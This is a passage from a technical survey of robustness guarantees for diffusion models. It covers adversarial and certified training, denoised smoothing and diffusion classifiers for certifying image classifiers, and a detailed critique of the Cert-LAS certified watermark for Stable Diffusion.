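Full invariance isn't ideal either, because some small changes to a picture are real detail. Briglia and colleagues add either random or adversarial perturbations during training, and the random kind is simple enough to analyse. Suppose that the noisy picture contains noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that training adds more of standard deviation $s$ without telling the network. The best guess at the clean picture is then the one for a total noise of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$. For a Gaussian feature of the data that varies with standard deviation $v$, such as a faint texture, this guess keeps a fraction

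$$\frac{v^2}{v^2+\sigma^2+s^2}$$

of what the network sees. With $v=\sigma=0.1$, ordinary training keeps a half. With $s=0.2$, the fraction falls to a sixth. A large feature with $v=1$ hardly changes, going from 99 to 95 per cent.

A more robust denoiser tends to smooth away fine texture. If the texture belongs to the real pictures, the output loses detail and the FID should rise. But if the texture is grain that got into the training set by accident, an ordinary diffusion model learns to reproduce it, and a robust one can leave some of it out. In that case, the FID should fall if the reference pictures are clean.

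The published results fit the favourable case. In the final version of *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026), Briglia and co-authors tested the method on CIFAR-10, CelebA's celebrity faces and LSUN's bedrooms. They report better robustness and preserved fidelity under severe noise, corrupted data and adversarial tests. Smoothing has something to remove in all of these conditions, so the results are weaker evidence about how much the method reduces image quality when a model is trained on clean pictures and used without an attacker.

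Robustness can also improve clean generation, because each sampling step starts from the output of earlier steps, including their errors. The network is trained on real pictures with added Gaussian noise, which don't contain those errors. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, treat the errors as perturbations. They show that training for the worst distribution of inputs near the usual one can reduce this mismatch and is equivalent to adversarial training. They find that consistency models, a type of few-step generator, have the same mismatch and the same remedy.

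The perturbations in this case come from the sampler, so they are usually much smaller than those an attacker would choose. A little smoothing can offset the harm it does to image quality by keeping errors from building up. The FID gains from sharing time steps also came from removing steepness, and they shrank when the sharing went too far. Certified training smooths the model much more, since the bound has to hold at every point in the permitted region, including points that no sampler or attacker would reach.

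Corrupted training data call for another kind of robustness. Dao, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset*, deal with outliers, meaning pictures that don't belong in the training set. They learn the denoising steps with a form of optimal transport that doesn't have to match every training picture. *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss* (2024) changes the training loss instead. For a prediction error of length $u$, a pseudo-Huber loss is

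$$\sqrt{u^2+c^2}-c,$$

which behaves like a squared error when $u$ is small compared with $c$ and grows only in proportion to $u$ when it is large. With $c=1$, an error of 10 counts about 22 times as much as an error of 1, whereas under the squared error it would count 100 times as much. An outlier therefore has less influence on the network.

Neither method proves a limit on how far a given number of bad pictures could shift the output. The altered loss can also make the model less accurate when trained on clean data. A diffusion model learns the score only because the average of the possible noises minimises the squared error. A pseudo-Huber loss gives less weight to extreme values, so when the possible noises are spread unevenly around their average, the network learns a value slightly different from that average.

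## Why do diffusion models help to certify classifiers?

Some of the strongest certificates for image classifiers come from systems that use a diffusion model as one component. These certificates apply to the label the classifier outputs, not to the images the diffusion model produces along the way. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is therefore compatible with the view of Qi and colleagues that classifier certificates don't transfer to diffusion models.

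### Denoise once, classify and vote

Randomized smoothing needs a base model that usually labels very noisy pictures correctly, and ordinary classifiers are bad at this. In 2020, Salman and co-authors proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, but they had to train the denoiser themselves. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser.

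The noisy pictures in smoothing and in diffusion differ only in scale. Smoothing produces $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, while a diffusion model trains on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Multiplying the first by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the second if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Since $\bar\alpha_t$ falls steadily as $t$ grows, each $\sigma$ has one matching timestep. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from $-1$ to 1 rather than the standard 0 to 1, which doubles $\sigma$. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 therefore becomes 1, and the matching timestep has $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, where picture and noise have equal weights.

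At that timestep, the network predicts the noise once, which gives an estimate of the clean picture, and an ordinary classifier labels the estimate. Carlini and colleagues repeat this for 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture. They take the most common label as the prediction and compute the certified radius from its share of the votes, using the usual smoothing formula.

The certificate requires no proof about the denoiser, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base model that returns a label, and here the base model is the denoiser and classifier together. If the denoiser turned every noisy copy into the same truck, "truck" would win every vote and have a valid but useless certificate. If it produced unrelated pictures at random, no label would win a clear majority and the certifier would abstain. A bad denoiser can reduce the number of inputs certified with the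 correct label, but it can't make a certificate invalid, even if it contains attention layers and has an enormous Lipschitz constant. The guarantee covers only the result of the vote, so a single run of the denoiser and classifier may still be easy to fool.

Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71.1 per cent on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above any earlier method. They used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as the denoiser and a classifier with 305 million. At radius 3, their certified accuracy was only 13.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for the best earlier method they list. A large radius needs heavy noise, and they suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model generates content from the wrong class.

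Running the full random sampler instead of a single step makes the denoised pictures sharper but harder to classify. Many of the added details don't belong to the original picture, probably because the fresh noise at each step destroys information about it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra denoising steps add variance. A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, and on CIFAR-10 it did better than a single step. At $\sigma=1$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on the denoised pictures from 35.8 to 53.8 per cent, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

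Part of a diffusion model's advantage as a denoiser comes from training on many noise levels. In another CIFAR-10 test, Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only at $\sigma=0.5$. At that noise level, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1 per cent of the pictures cleaned by this denoiser and 72.3 per cent of those cleaned by an ordinary diffusion model.

### Where the gain comes from

The 14-point lead on ImageNet seems to come mostly from the classifier. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) further trained BEiT, the type of classifier that Carlini and colleagues had used, on noisy images. Without any denoiser, it reached a certified accuracy of 70.2 per cent at radius 0.5 and 38.4 per cent at radius 1.5, compared with 71.1 and 38.1 per cent for denoised smoothing. ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier, reached 48.6 per cent at radius 0.5 after training on noisy images and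 49.0 per cent with a diffusion model. So the diffusion model mainly makes it possible to certify a good classifier without retraining it.

DiffSmooth combines a diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy pictures. It denoises each noisy copy once, adds a smaller amount of noise to the result 21 separate times, and averages the classifier's confidences. The label with the highest average counts as one vote. The added noise makes the denoised pictures more like those the classifier was trained on. Without it, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was only 31.8 per cent.

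With the second round of noise, Zhang and colleagues reached 53.0 per cent at that radius. They give the previous best as 36.0 per cent in their abstract, but their results include baselines of 38.1 and 38.4 per cent. The extra classifier runs add fairly little time, at least with ResNet-50. Certifying one picture took 564 seconds with one extra noise draw per copy, including 553 seconds of denoising, and 776 seconds with 21 draws.

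DiffSmooth was also tested with the total number of classifier predictions held at 10,000, which left at most 2,000 noisy copies for the vote. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 fell to about 40 per cent. The smaller number of votes explains this drop, so it is not evidence that most of the improvement came from extra computation. Even 2,000 unanimous votes can certify a radius of only about $2.7\sigma$, or 1.35 at $\sigma=0.5$. Reaching 1.5 requires $\sigma=1$, the next noise level in the test, where DiffSmooth's certified accuracy at that radius is only 43.0 per cent even with 10,000 copies.

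### Labels from prediction errors

Chen and colleagues use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Their diffusion classifier relies on a model trained with labels, which can estimate the clean picture behind a noisy one for a given label, such as "cat". To classify a picture, it adds noise, estimates the clean picture under each label, and measures how far each estimate is from the actual picture. It repeats this over many noise draws and noise levels, then chooses the label with the smallest average error.

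Write $h(x+\sigma_t\epsilon,t,y)$ for the model's guess given the label $y$, $D$ for the number of pixel values and $T$ for the number of noise levels. Each label receives the score

$$s_y(x)=-\frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\left[\lVert h(x+\sigma_t\epsilon,t,y)-x\rVert^2\right],$$

where the fixed weights $w_t$ come from the ELBO, the lower bound on log-probability that also appears in VAE training. A label with a small error is one under which the model considers the picture likely. If all labels are equally common, Bayes' rule then suggests the confidences $e^{s_y}/\sum_{y'}e^{s_{y'}}$.

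These confidences have a finite Lipschitz constant even if the network is very steep. Expanding the square gives $\lVert h\rVert^2-2h\cdot x+\lVert x\rVert^2$. The last term is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the confidences. The network's output enters the other two terms only as an average over Gaussian noise. The average of any function with values between 0 and 1 over noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes by at most about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The guessed pixel values also lie between 0 and 1, so the noise limits how fast each score can change.

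Chen and colleagues show that the resulting bound doesn't grow with the size of the picture, because the score divides the error by $D$. However, the same division brings the labels' confidences closer together, which reduces the margin. The certified radius cannot exceed 0.39, and in practice it averaged 0.156. The calculation assumes that an attacker can lower the winning confidence at the fastest possible rate over the whole distance, which is usually too pessimistic.

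To certify larger radii, Chen and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the diffusion classifier, which must then label noisy pictures. Their best version first guesses the clean picture without using a label. It then adds more noise to the noisy picture, makes new guesses using each label, and picks the label whose guesses stay closest to the first one. The reasoning behind this rule comes from the ELBO. If that reasoning were wrong, the classifier would make more mistakes, but the certificate's radius formula would still hold.

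On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, this method reached a certified accuracy of 82.2 per cent at radius 0.25 and 70.7 per cent at radius 0.5. The best earlier results were 76.6 and 64.6 per cent, from DensePure, a method by Xiao and co-authors. DensePure denoises each noisy copy several times, using multiple steps each time, and chooses the copy's label by a vote over the results. It used a classifier trained on extra data, whereas Chen and colleagues used a single diffusion model and no extra data.

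Certifying one picture with 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels takes about 100 million network evaluations. (The paper gives a billion, which doesn't match its formula.) Chen and colleagues reduced this number by using the same noise draws for every label. Suppose the error varies by about 10 from draw to draw, while the right label's error is lower by only 1 on average. Estimating that difference to within about 0.5 takes around 800 draws if two labels use separate draws. If they share draws and the difference in their errors varies by only 2, then 16 draws are enough. In their CIFAR-10 test, using eight noise levels gave the same accuracy as using many more.

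For data with many labels, the researchers added a quick first pass that discards unlikely labels. They report that these techniques reduced the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Even so, they tested ImageNet only at 64 by 64 pixels, because they had no diffusion model trained with labels at 256 by 256. Using 1,000 noisy copies per picture, they reached a certified accuracy of 38.3 per cent at radius 0.5, compared with 31.5 per cent for the best other method at that size.

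### Faster and more accurate versions

Newer methods need even less computation or correct the denoiser's mistakes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network, rRCM, to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. The network first learns to give similar internal descriptions to neighbouring points on the path from a noisy picture to a clean one, then learns to label noisy pictures. Certifying an ImageNet picture with 10,000 copies took six seconds, compared with almost four minutes for denoised smoothing and 52 minutes for DensePure.

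Denoisers can also make consistent mistakes. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, describe denoisers that repeatedly restore the wrong kind of object, for instance because they associate it with the background. The wrong label then leads by a large margin and can receive a large certified radius. Jeong and Shin retrain the denoiser to produce varied pictures when it can't recover the original, which makes the certifier more likely to abstain. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a different source of error, in which the diffusion model misjudges the added noise and so gives the classifier pictures unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand these errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

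Choosing the noise level is also difficult, since light noise gives small radii and heavy noise lowers accuracy. The system could choose a level for each picture, but an attacker might then change the choice. Jeong and Shin report that some schemes of this kind did not give valid certificates. Sun, Mao and Vechev solve this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) by smoothing the choice of noise level as well. The certified radius is then the smaller of two radii, one for the noise level and one for the label. Sun and colleagues also formalised their proofs in Lean.

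The table gives certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet pictures, in per cent.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing with BEiT (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| DiffSmooth with BEiT (2023) | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 |
| Denoised smoothing with a smaller classifier (2025 rerun) | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| rRCM, largest version (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
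| Dual smoothing (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The dual smoothing figures come from one system with one rule for choosing the noise. In the other rows, each figure is the best result at that radius across several noise levels, so no single classifier achieves every figure in any of those rows.

The choice of classifier also makes a large difference. Lei and colleagues reran the earlier methods with a smaller classifier, which is why denoised smoothing appears twice. DensePure's certified accuracy at radius 1 was 38.4 per cent in their rerun, but 67.0 per cent in the results that Emmanouilidis and colleagues list. rRCM therefore has higher certified accuracy than the original denoised smoothing only at the larger radii, though it is much faster.

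Other methods do not use diffusion. Emmanouilidis and colleagues timed their method at 2.7 minutes per ImageNet picture and denoised smoothing at 25.6 minutes. Their method reached 45.7 per cent at radius 1, but its radii depend on an estimated Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz-bounded networks of Hu and colleagues need no noise sampling.

### When the picture is the output

If a denoised-smoothing system returned the denoised picture instead of a label, there would be no majority label, and so no vote share to put into the radius formula. A diffusion classifier that returned a picture would also have no margin, because there would be no top label and runner-up to compare.

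Averaging the denoised pictures would restore some stability, for the same reason that averaging limits the slope of a diffusion classifier's scores. But when the attacker's limit equals $\sigma$, the total variation bound still allows each pixel value of the average to change by 0.38, or 97 brightness levels. The average would also be blurred. A diffusion classifier can tolerate changes in many pixels because it combines their errors into one score per label, and only the order of the scores matters. An ordinary sampler doesn't average its network's output over many noise draws at each step, so its stability again depends on the network's steepness.

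Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the denoised picture itself. With high probability, its distance from the original is at most the length of the attacker's change, plus roughly the length of the smoothing noise, plus a term that depends on the size of the score. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise alone is about as long as the distance from a plain mid-grey picture to the picture farthest from it, so the bound would hold even if every denoised picture came out plain mid-grey.

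A certificate can still cover a yes-or-no fact about the picture. Denoised smoothing, for example, already certifies that a particular classifier recognises a cat in the denoised picture. Some image editors add noise to a user's picture and let a diffusion model remove it, so the same guarantee could apply to their output. An attacker could still change the cat's colour, pose and background without violating that guarantee.

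## What does the certified watermark for Stable Diffusion guarantee?

Qi and colleagues certify a watermark in the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 using a yes-or-no fact of this kind, the label that a diffusion classifier gives to a generated picture. Their method, Cert-LAS, is meant for ownership disputes. A trusted authority obtains the weights of a suspected copy and tests them for the watermark, using information that only the owner has.

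Most earlier watermarks for diffusion models rely on a trigger, such as a rare word that makes the model add a hidden pattern to its pictures. The trigger can reveal the watermark. Qi and colleagues used a small language model to score prompts by how out of place their words were, and the triggers of SleeperMark and WatermarkDM, two watermarks without certificates, both scored above 95 per cent. Cert-LAS needs no trigger because it hides its signal in the model's response to an ordinary prompt, "a photo of a cat".

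### Cats that a private classifier calls dogs

The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a private diffusion classifier, which classifies images as either "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". The owner then fine-tunes a second copy for release. Its cat pictures should still look like cats to a person, but the private classifier should label them "a photo of a dog" with 55 per cent confidence.

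A label needs only more than half of the confidence, so this slight lean is enough to change nearly every label. Cat pictures from the unmarked model get the label "dog" 12.5 per cent of the time, and those from the marked model get it every time. (In the paper's notation, the label being counted is "cat", but these numbers only make sense if it is "dog".)

Training balances this goal against a penalty for pictures that differ in structure from the original model's. Aiming for more than 55 per cent barely improved detection and made the pictures differ more from the originals.

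### Noise where fine-tuning moves the weights

To make the watermark survive changes to the weights, training also adds Gaussian noise to the weights and requires the noisy copies to show the watermark. Qi and colleagues vary this noise across layers. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on six image collections, much the same layers changed most each time. Normalisation weights and parts of the attention layers changed a lot, while the layers that process the time step hardly changed.

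Cert-LAS makes the noise in each layer proportional to how far that layer moves in a short fine-tuning run. If layer $l$ has $d_l$ weights and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_l$, the noise levels must satisfy

$$\frac{\sum_l d_l\,\sigma_l^2}{\sum_l d_l}=\sigma_u^2,\qquad \sigma_u=0.01.$$

For example, suppose a network has one layer of 900 weights and another of 100, and each weight in the smaller layer typically moves three times as far. The noise level is then about 0.0075 for the larger layer and 0.0224 for the smaller one, which gives the same overall noise as 0.01 on every weight.

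Training on noisy weights is slow because each update averages over many noisy copies of the model. Qi and colleagues argue that the copies give nearly identical gradients early in training, so they start with one copy and double the number at regular intervals, up to a maximum. This schedule cut training from 9.4 to 2.2 hours on four A100 graphics processors. WatermarkDM took 3.2 hours and SleeperMark took 13.7.

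Even without the schedule, Cert-LAS trained faster than a watermark with no certificate. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that certified training at this scale is "computationally prohibitive". But Cert-LAS starts from a model that is already trained, and training Stable Diffusion from scratch with noisy weights would take far more computation.

### From 860 million weights to one number

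To test a suspect model, the authority makes many noisy copies of its weights, generates pictures of cats with each copy, and has the private classifier label them. The share labelled "dog" is the watermark rate. The authority does the same with an unmarked reference model and declares a match if the suspect's rate is above a threshold $\tau$, which depends on the reference model's rate.

This reduction to a rate makes the certificate possible. Generated pictures have no stable majority answer, but the share of them labelled "dog" is a single number between 0 and 1. *IPCert* (2023), one of the earlier certificates for classifiers, also certifies a rate.

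Let $U$ be the share of "dog" labels from one noisy copy of the marked model. The owner picks thresholds $0=s_0<s_1<\dots<s_m\le1$ and estimates a lower bound $P_j$ on the probability that $U$ is at least $s_j$. Whether $U$ reaches $s_j$ is a yes-or-no question about weights with Gaussian noise, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies. If a thief changes the weights by $\delta$, the probability is still at least

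$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_j)-\lVert\delta\rVert_\sigma\right),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_l\frac{\lVert\delta^l\rVert^2}{\sigma_l^2}},$$

where $\delta^l$ is the change to layer $l$. The weighted length $\lVert\delta\rVert_\sigma$ measures the change to each layer in units of that layer's noise.

The last step combines these probabilities into a bound on the average of $U$. Each time $U$ passes another threshold, it has gained at least the gap between that threshold and the one before, so

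$$\mathbb E[U]\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_j)-\lVert\delta\rVert_\sigma\right).$$

The certified radius is the largest weighted length for which the right-hand side stays above $\tau$.

Suppose that $U$ is at least 0.5 for 99 per cent of noisy copies and equal to 1 for 90 per cent of them. After a change of weighted length 1, these shares are still at least 91 and 61 per cent, so the average of $U$ is at least 0.76. At length 2, this bound falls to 0.43. With a threshold of 0.426, which Qi and colleagues report for one set of tests, the certified radius would be about 2. They compute the bound from 100 levels of $U$ instead of the two used here, which makes it more precise.

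The proof relies on the decision boundary between "cat" and "dog". Qi and colleagues say diffusion models lack such a boundary, but here a classifier added after the generator provides one. The proof does not use the score, the sampler or the attention layers.

They also prove that the bound is tight, as Cohen and colleagues did for classifiers, so certifying a larger change would require information beyond the measured probabilities.

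### Radius and image quality

The table compares Cert-LAS with a baseline that puts the same noise on every weight. The noise scale multiplies all the noise levels, and all radii are in units of the noise at scale 1.

| Noise scale | Noise across layers | FID | CLIP score | Verification success rate | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | none | 25.23 | 31.22 | none | none |
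| 1.0 | Uniform | 27.48 | 31.05 | 0.812 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | Cert-LAS | 25.91 | 31.13 | 1.000 | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | Uniform | 26.33 | 31.13 | 0.647 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | Cert-LAS | 26.54 | 31.10 | 0.938 | 1.68 |
| 1.4 | Uniform | 25.82 | 31.14 | 0.385 | 0.00 |
| 1.4 | Cert-LAS | 26.96 | 31.08 | 0.847 | 1.43 |

At scale 1, the watermark raises FID by 0.68, about the same as SleeperMark, which reached 25.85. The loss is small partly because the noisy copies exist only during training and testing, and people who download the model get weights without noise. The FID appears to describe this released model rather than the smoothed model that the certificate covers.

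Raising the noise scale to 1.2 increases the radius but makes the pictures slightly worse. At 1.4, the radius is smaller and the pictures are worse than at 1.2. With the uniform baseline, FID improves as the noise grows, but only because the model stops learning the watermark, so FID should be reported with a second measure.

Layer-dependent noise clearly helps the watermark survive in training. However, Qi and colleagues compute the baseline's radius with the simpler formula from earlier work, so part of the gap between 0.81 and 1.48 may come from the difference in formulas.

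The number of noisy copies may also limit the radius. The owner estimates each $P_j$ from a sample and subtracts an allowance for sampling error, given by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 100 copies and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is 0.12. Even if every copy gives a rate of 1, the estimate of $P_j$ is only 0.88 after the allowance, and a threshold of 0.426 gives a radius of 1.35. With 1,000 copies, the same watermark would have a radius of about 1.95.

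Testing takes longer with more copies. It took 2.22 hours with 100 copies and 100 pictures per copy, and 22.17 hours with 1,000 copies. Ten copies took 14 minutes, but by the same calculation they could certify only a radius of less than 0.5.

### How small is the certified change?

The certified radius of 1.48 can't be compared directly with the attack budgets of 0.2 to 0.8 in the paper's tests, because the two are in different units. The radius is a multiple of the noise level, while the budgets seem to be ordinary Euclidean lengths, since Qi and colleagues apply the same budgets to WatermarkDM and SleeperMark, which have no noise levels.

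With uniform noise of 0.01, a radius of 1.48 corresponds to a Euclidean length of 0.0148. The length is the same for Cert-LAS if the change is spread across the layers in proportion to the noise, roughly as fine-tuning would spread it. In the two-layer example, a change could have length 0.011 if it affected only the 900-weight layer, or 0.033 if it affected only the other layer.

Two sets of noise levels with the same overall budget can give different weighted distances for the same change, contrary to what the paper says. For example, a change confined to a layer with half the average noise counts twice as much under Cert-LAS as under uniform noise. A thief who mainly changes the layers with less noise may therefore leave the region that Cert-LAS certifies with a smaller change than it would take to leave the baseline's.

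A length of 0.0148 is tiny for a model of this size. A change of that length, spread evenly over the roughly 860 million weights of the denoising network, alters each weight by about half a millionth. The noise has a typical length of 293, almost 20,000 times the certified length.

Typical fine-tuning changes are much larger. Many users fine-tune with LoRA, which learns a compact update to some of the weight matrices. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) measured LoRA versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from an online marketplace. The average logarithm of the squared change per weight was $-6.92$, so a typical weight moved by about 0.00035. For a matrix of 320 by 320 weights, one of the smaller ones in the attention layers, the total change has length 0.11. Cert-LAS would need noise of about 0.075 in that layer to cover this change, which is more than seven times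 the average. A LoRA also usually changes many layers.

Full fine-tuning leaves the certified region even faster. In their study of the layers, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the full model at a learning rate of 0.00001. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the first step at that rate moves nearly every weight by about 0.00001. The whole update then has a length of 0.29, so the certificate would no longer apply after a single step.

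| Change to the weights | Euclidean length | Multiple of the certified length |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius of Cert-LAS | 0.0148 | 1 |
| Rounding all weights to 16 bits, if they are around 0.01 in size | 0.065 | 4 |
| Typical public LoRA, in one 320 by 320 matrix | 0.11 | 7 |
| Smallest attack in the tests | 0.2 | 14 |
| First Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 | 0.29 | 20 |
| Largest attack in the tests | 0.8 | 54 |

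The second row shows that the certificate covers only small changes to the weights. Saving the model in a common 16-bit format, even without intending to remove the watermark, would probably change the weights more than the theorem allows.

Fine-tuning also doesn't settle at a particular distance from the original weights that a better certificate could be designed to cover. *DeLoRA* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning methods, tracked one attention matrix in Stable Diffusion and found that LoRA training kept moving it further from its original values, even after results had peaked.

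Certificates for small classifiers have a milder version of this problem. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* that fine-tuning would move the weights out of the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of one pass through the training data. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight, a hundred times the average in Cert-LAS, and their certified lengths were correspondingly larger.

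Cert-LAS couldn't easily extend its guarantee to the tested attacks by adding more noise. If the radius stayed at 1.48 noise units, certifying a change of length 0.2, the smallest attack in the tests, would require average noise of about 0.135, but the watermark was already weakening at 0.014.

### Attacks beyond the certified radius

The watermark nevertheless survived much larger weight changes in tests. The next table shows the percentage of pictures from attacked models in which each method detected its watermark, with the false alarm rate held to one in a million. The attacks searched for the weight changes within each budget that would damage the watermark most.

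| Method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WatermarkDM | 78.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SleeperMark | 99.9 | 86.1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Cert-LAS, no noise at verification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cert-LAS, with noise at verification | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 96.5 |

The theorem can't explain the last row, because a change of length 0.2 is about 20 noise units, and at that distance the guaranteed watermark rate is practically zero. More likely, the attack found a precise adjustment that worked for one exact set of weights, and the much larger noise at verification disrupted it.

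If so, an attack designed to work on noisy copies might do better. The paper describes training the attacked model until the private classifier gives the correct label, but doesn't mention averaging over the verifier's noise. Attacks that average over a defence's randomness have substantially lowered the measured robustness of classifiers, so the 96.5 per cent figure may be too high.

When no noise was added during verification, Cert-LAS failed at every budget, including 0.2, which barely affected SleeperMark. Training with noise therefore didn't make the released model itself resistant to deliberate attacks.

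Watermarks survive ordinary fine-tuning more easily. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on any of four collections of pictures, Cert-LAS detected its watermark at least 99.1 per cent of the time with noise and 98.7 per cent without. SleeperMark, which has no certificate, did nearly as well against a thief who only wants to adapt the model, with a detection rate of at least 98.4 per cent. The Cert-LAS watermark also survived moderate pruning and reduced numerical precision. Its detection rate fell clearly only when the weights were reduced to four bits, which had already damaged the pictures.

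These tests show that Cert-LAS is a strong watermark in practice, but its certificate covers almost none of that strength. Every attack in the table falls outside the "measurable limit" in the lay summary by Qi and colleagues.

### Approximations in the statistical test

The smoothing inequality is exact, but the ownership test built around it isn't. Qi and colleagues set the threshold with a paired t-test, which compares the suspect's watermark rate with the reference model's while allowing for random variation. If $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the reference rate, $M$ the number of noisy copies and $N$ the number of pictures from each, the measured watermark rate $w$ has to satisfy

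$$\sqrt{MN}\,(w-\zeta)\;>\;t_\alpha\sqrt{w(1-w)+\zeta(1-\zeta)},$$

where $t_\alpha$ is about 1.66 for 100 pictures and a 5 per cent significance level. Solving for $w$ gives the threshold $\tau$.

The formula treats all $MN$ labels as independent, but each noisy copy produces $N$ of them. If the noise destroys the watermark in one copy, all the pictures from that copy can lose it. With 100 copies and 100 pictures each, the formula gives a threshold at most about 0.012 above $\zeta$. If pictures from the same copy always got the same label, the threshold would have to be about 0.12 above $\zeta$.

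The paper also justifies the t-test by saying that average success rates between 0 and 1 satisfy the test's normality assumption. A limited range doesn't make a quantity normally distributed, although averages over many independent trials are often approximately normal.

Another gap is that the theorem proves only that the *expected* watermark rate stays above $\tau$, while the authority measures the rate on a sample. If the expected rate were only just above $\tau$, the measured rate would fall below $\tau$ about half the time. Allowing for this sampling error would close the gap but make the certified radius slightly smaller.

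Wrongly flagging a model that has no watermark is a more serious concern. When Qi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL, which has no watermark, 31.2 per cent of its cat pictures got the label "dog", compared with 12.5 per cent for the reference model. The model was not wrongly flagged because the threshold was 42.6 per cent.

With 10,000 pictures, the t-test adds only about one percentage point to $\zeta$. If the authority used that many, most of the gap between 12.5 and 42.6 per cent came from the margin in $\zeta$ for error in estimating the reference rate. Drawing more samples from the reference model would shrink this margin and could bring the threshold below 31.2 per cent. The test would then flag Stable Diffusion XL, because it checks only whether a suspect differs from one reference model, not whether it contains the watermark.

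Using several unrelated reference models and taking the highest rate would reduce this risk. The other innocent models in the tests had rates below 13 per cent. But the robustness theorem covers only what happens to a marked model when someone changes its weights, so it gives no guarantee against false accusations.

The reported success rates are also ambiguous. After attacks of length 0.8, Cert-LAS had a verification success rate of about 0.67. The paper defines this as the share of verification attempts that succeed, so about one in three would fail. In another passage, however, the term seems to mean the share of pictures with the watermark label. In that case, 0.67 would be well above a threshold of 0.426, and the authority would recognise the model.

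### What the authority needs

Qi and colleagues suggest that the authority could get the suspect's weights through a court, a hosting platform or a forensic investigation. If the thief offers the model only through a website, the owner can still request cat pictures and run the private classifier on them. This version of the check has no certificate, and it failed at every attack budget in the table.

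The suspect model must also have the same layers as the original, or the distance between their weights has no meaning. A thief could train a network with different layers to imitate the stolen model's pictures, and the theorem wouldn't cover it. Even when the layers match, different weights can compute the same function, so two models whose weights are far apart can still behave the same way.

The owner must keep the private classifier available and secret. When Qi and colleagues replaced it at verification with versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 fine-tuned on other pictures, the watermark rate fell below 5 per cent. This dependence on the classifier makes it harder for an outsider to detect or forge the watermark, but an owner who loses the classifier also loses the proof. The experiments used the public Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the classifier, whereas a real owner would need one that nobody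 else has.

The certified radii come from one model and one pair of prompts, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The watermark also worked with ships and trucks, with other prompt wordings, and with ten classes. It survived fine-tuning in Stable Diffusion XL and in Sana, a transformer-based generator. For these variations, Qi and colleagues report detection and verification rates but no certified radius.

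## What weaker guarantees exist for generated outputs?

The Cert-LAS theorem holds for every weight change within its radius, but the radius is tiny. Other guarantees for diffusion models are weaker, which lets them cover larger or more natural changes. Some average over random changes instead of covering the worst one. Others concern a very small generator, a single output or the training data.

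### Random typing errors

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, ask how often a random typing error alters the pictures that a prompt produces. For a prompt $x$, they define robustness as

$$R(x)=\sum_{x'}\Pr(x')\;\mathbf 1\big[P(\cdot\mid x')=P(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x'$ ranges over the misspelt prompts that a random procedure can produce, $\Pr(x')$ is the probability of each, and $P(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of images generated from $x$. A robustness of 0.8 means that 80 per cent of random misspellings leave the distribution unchanged. The definition excludes misspellings that move the text encoding too far, since "a red bell" is a different request from "a red ball".

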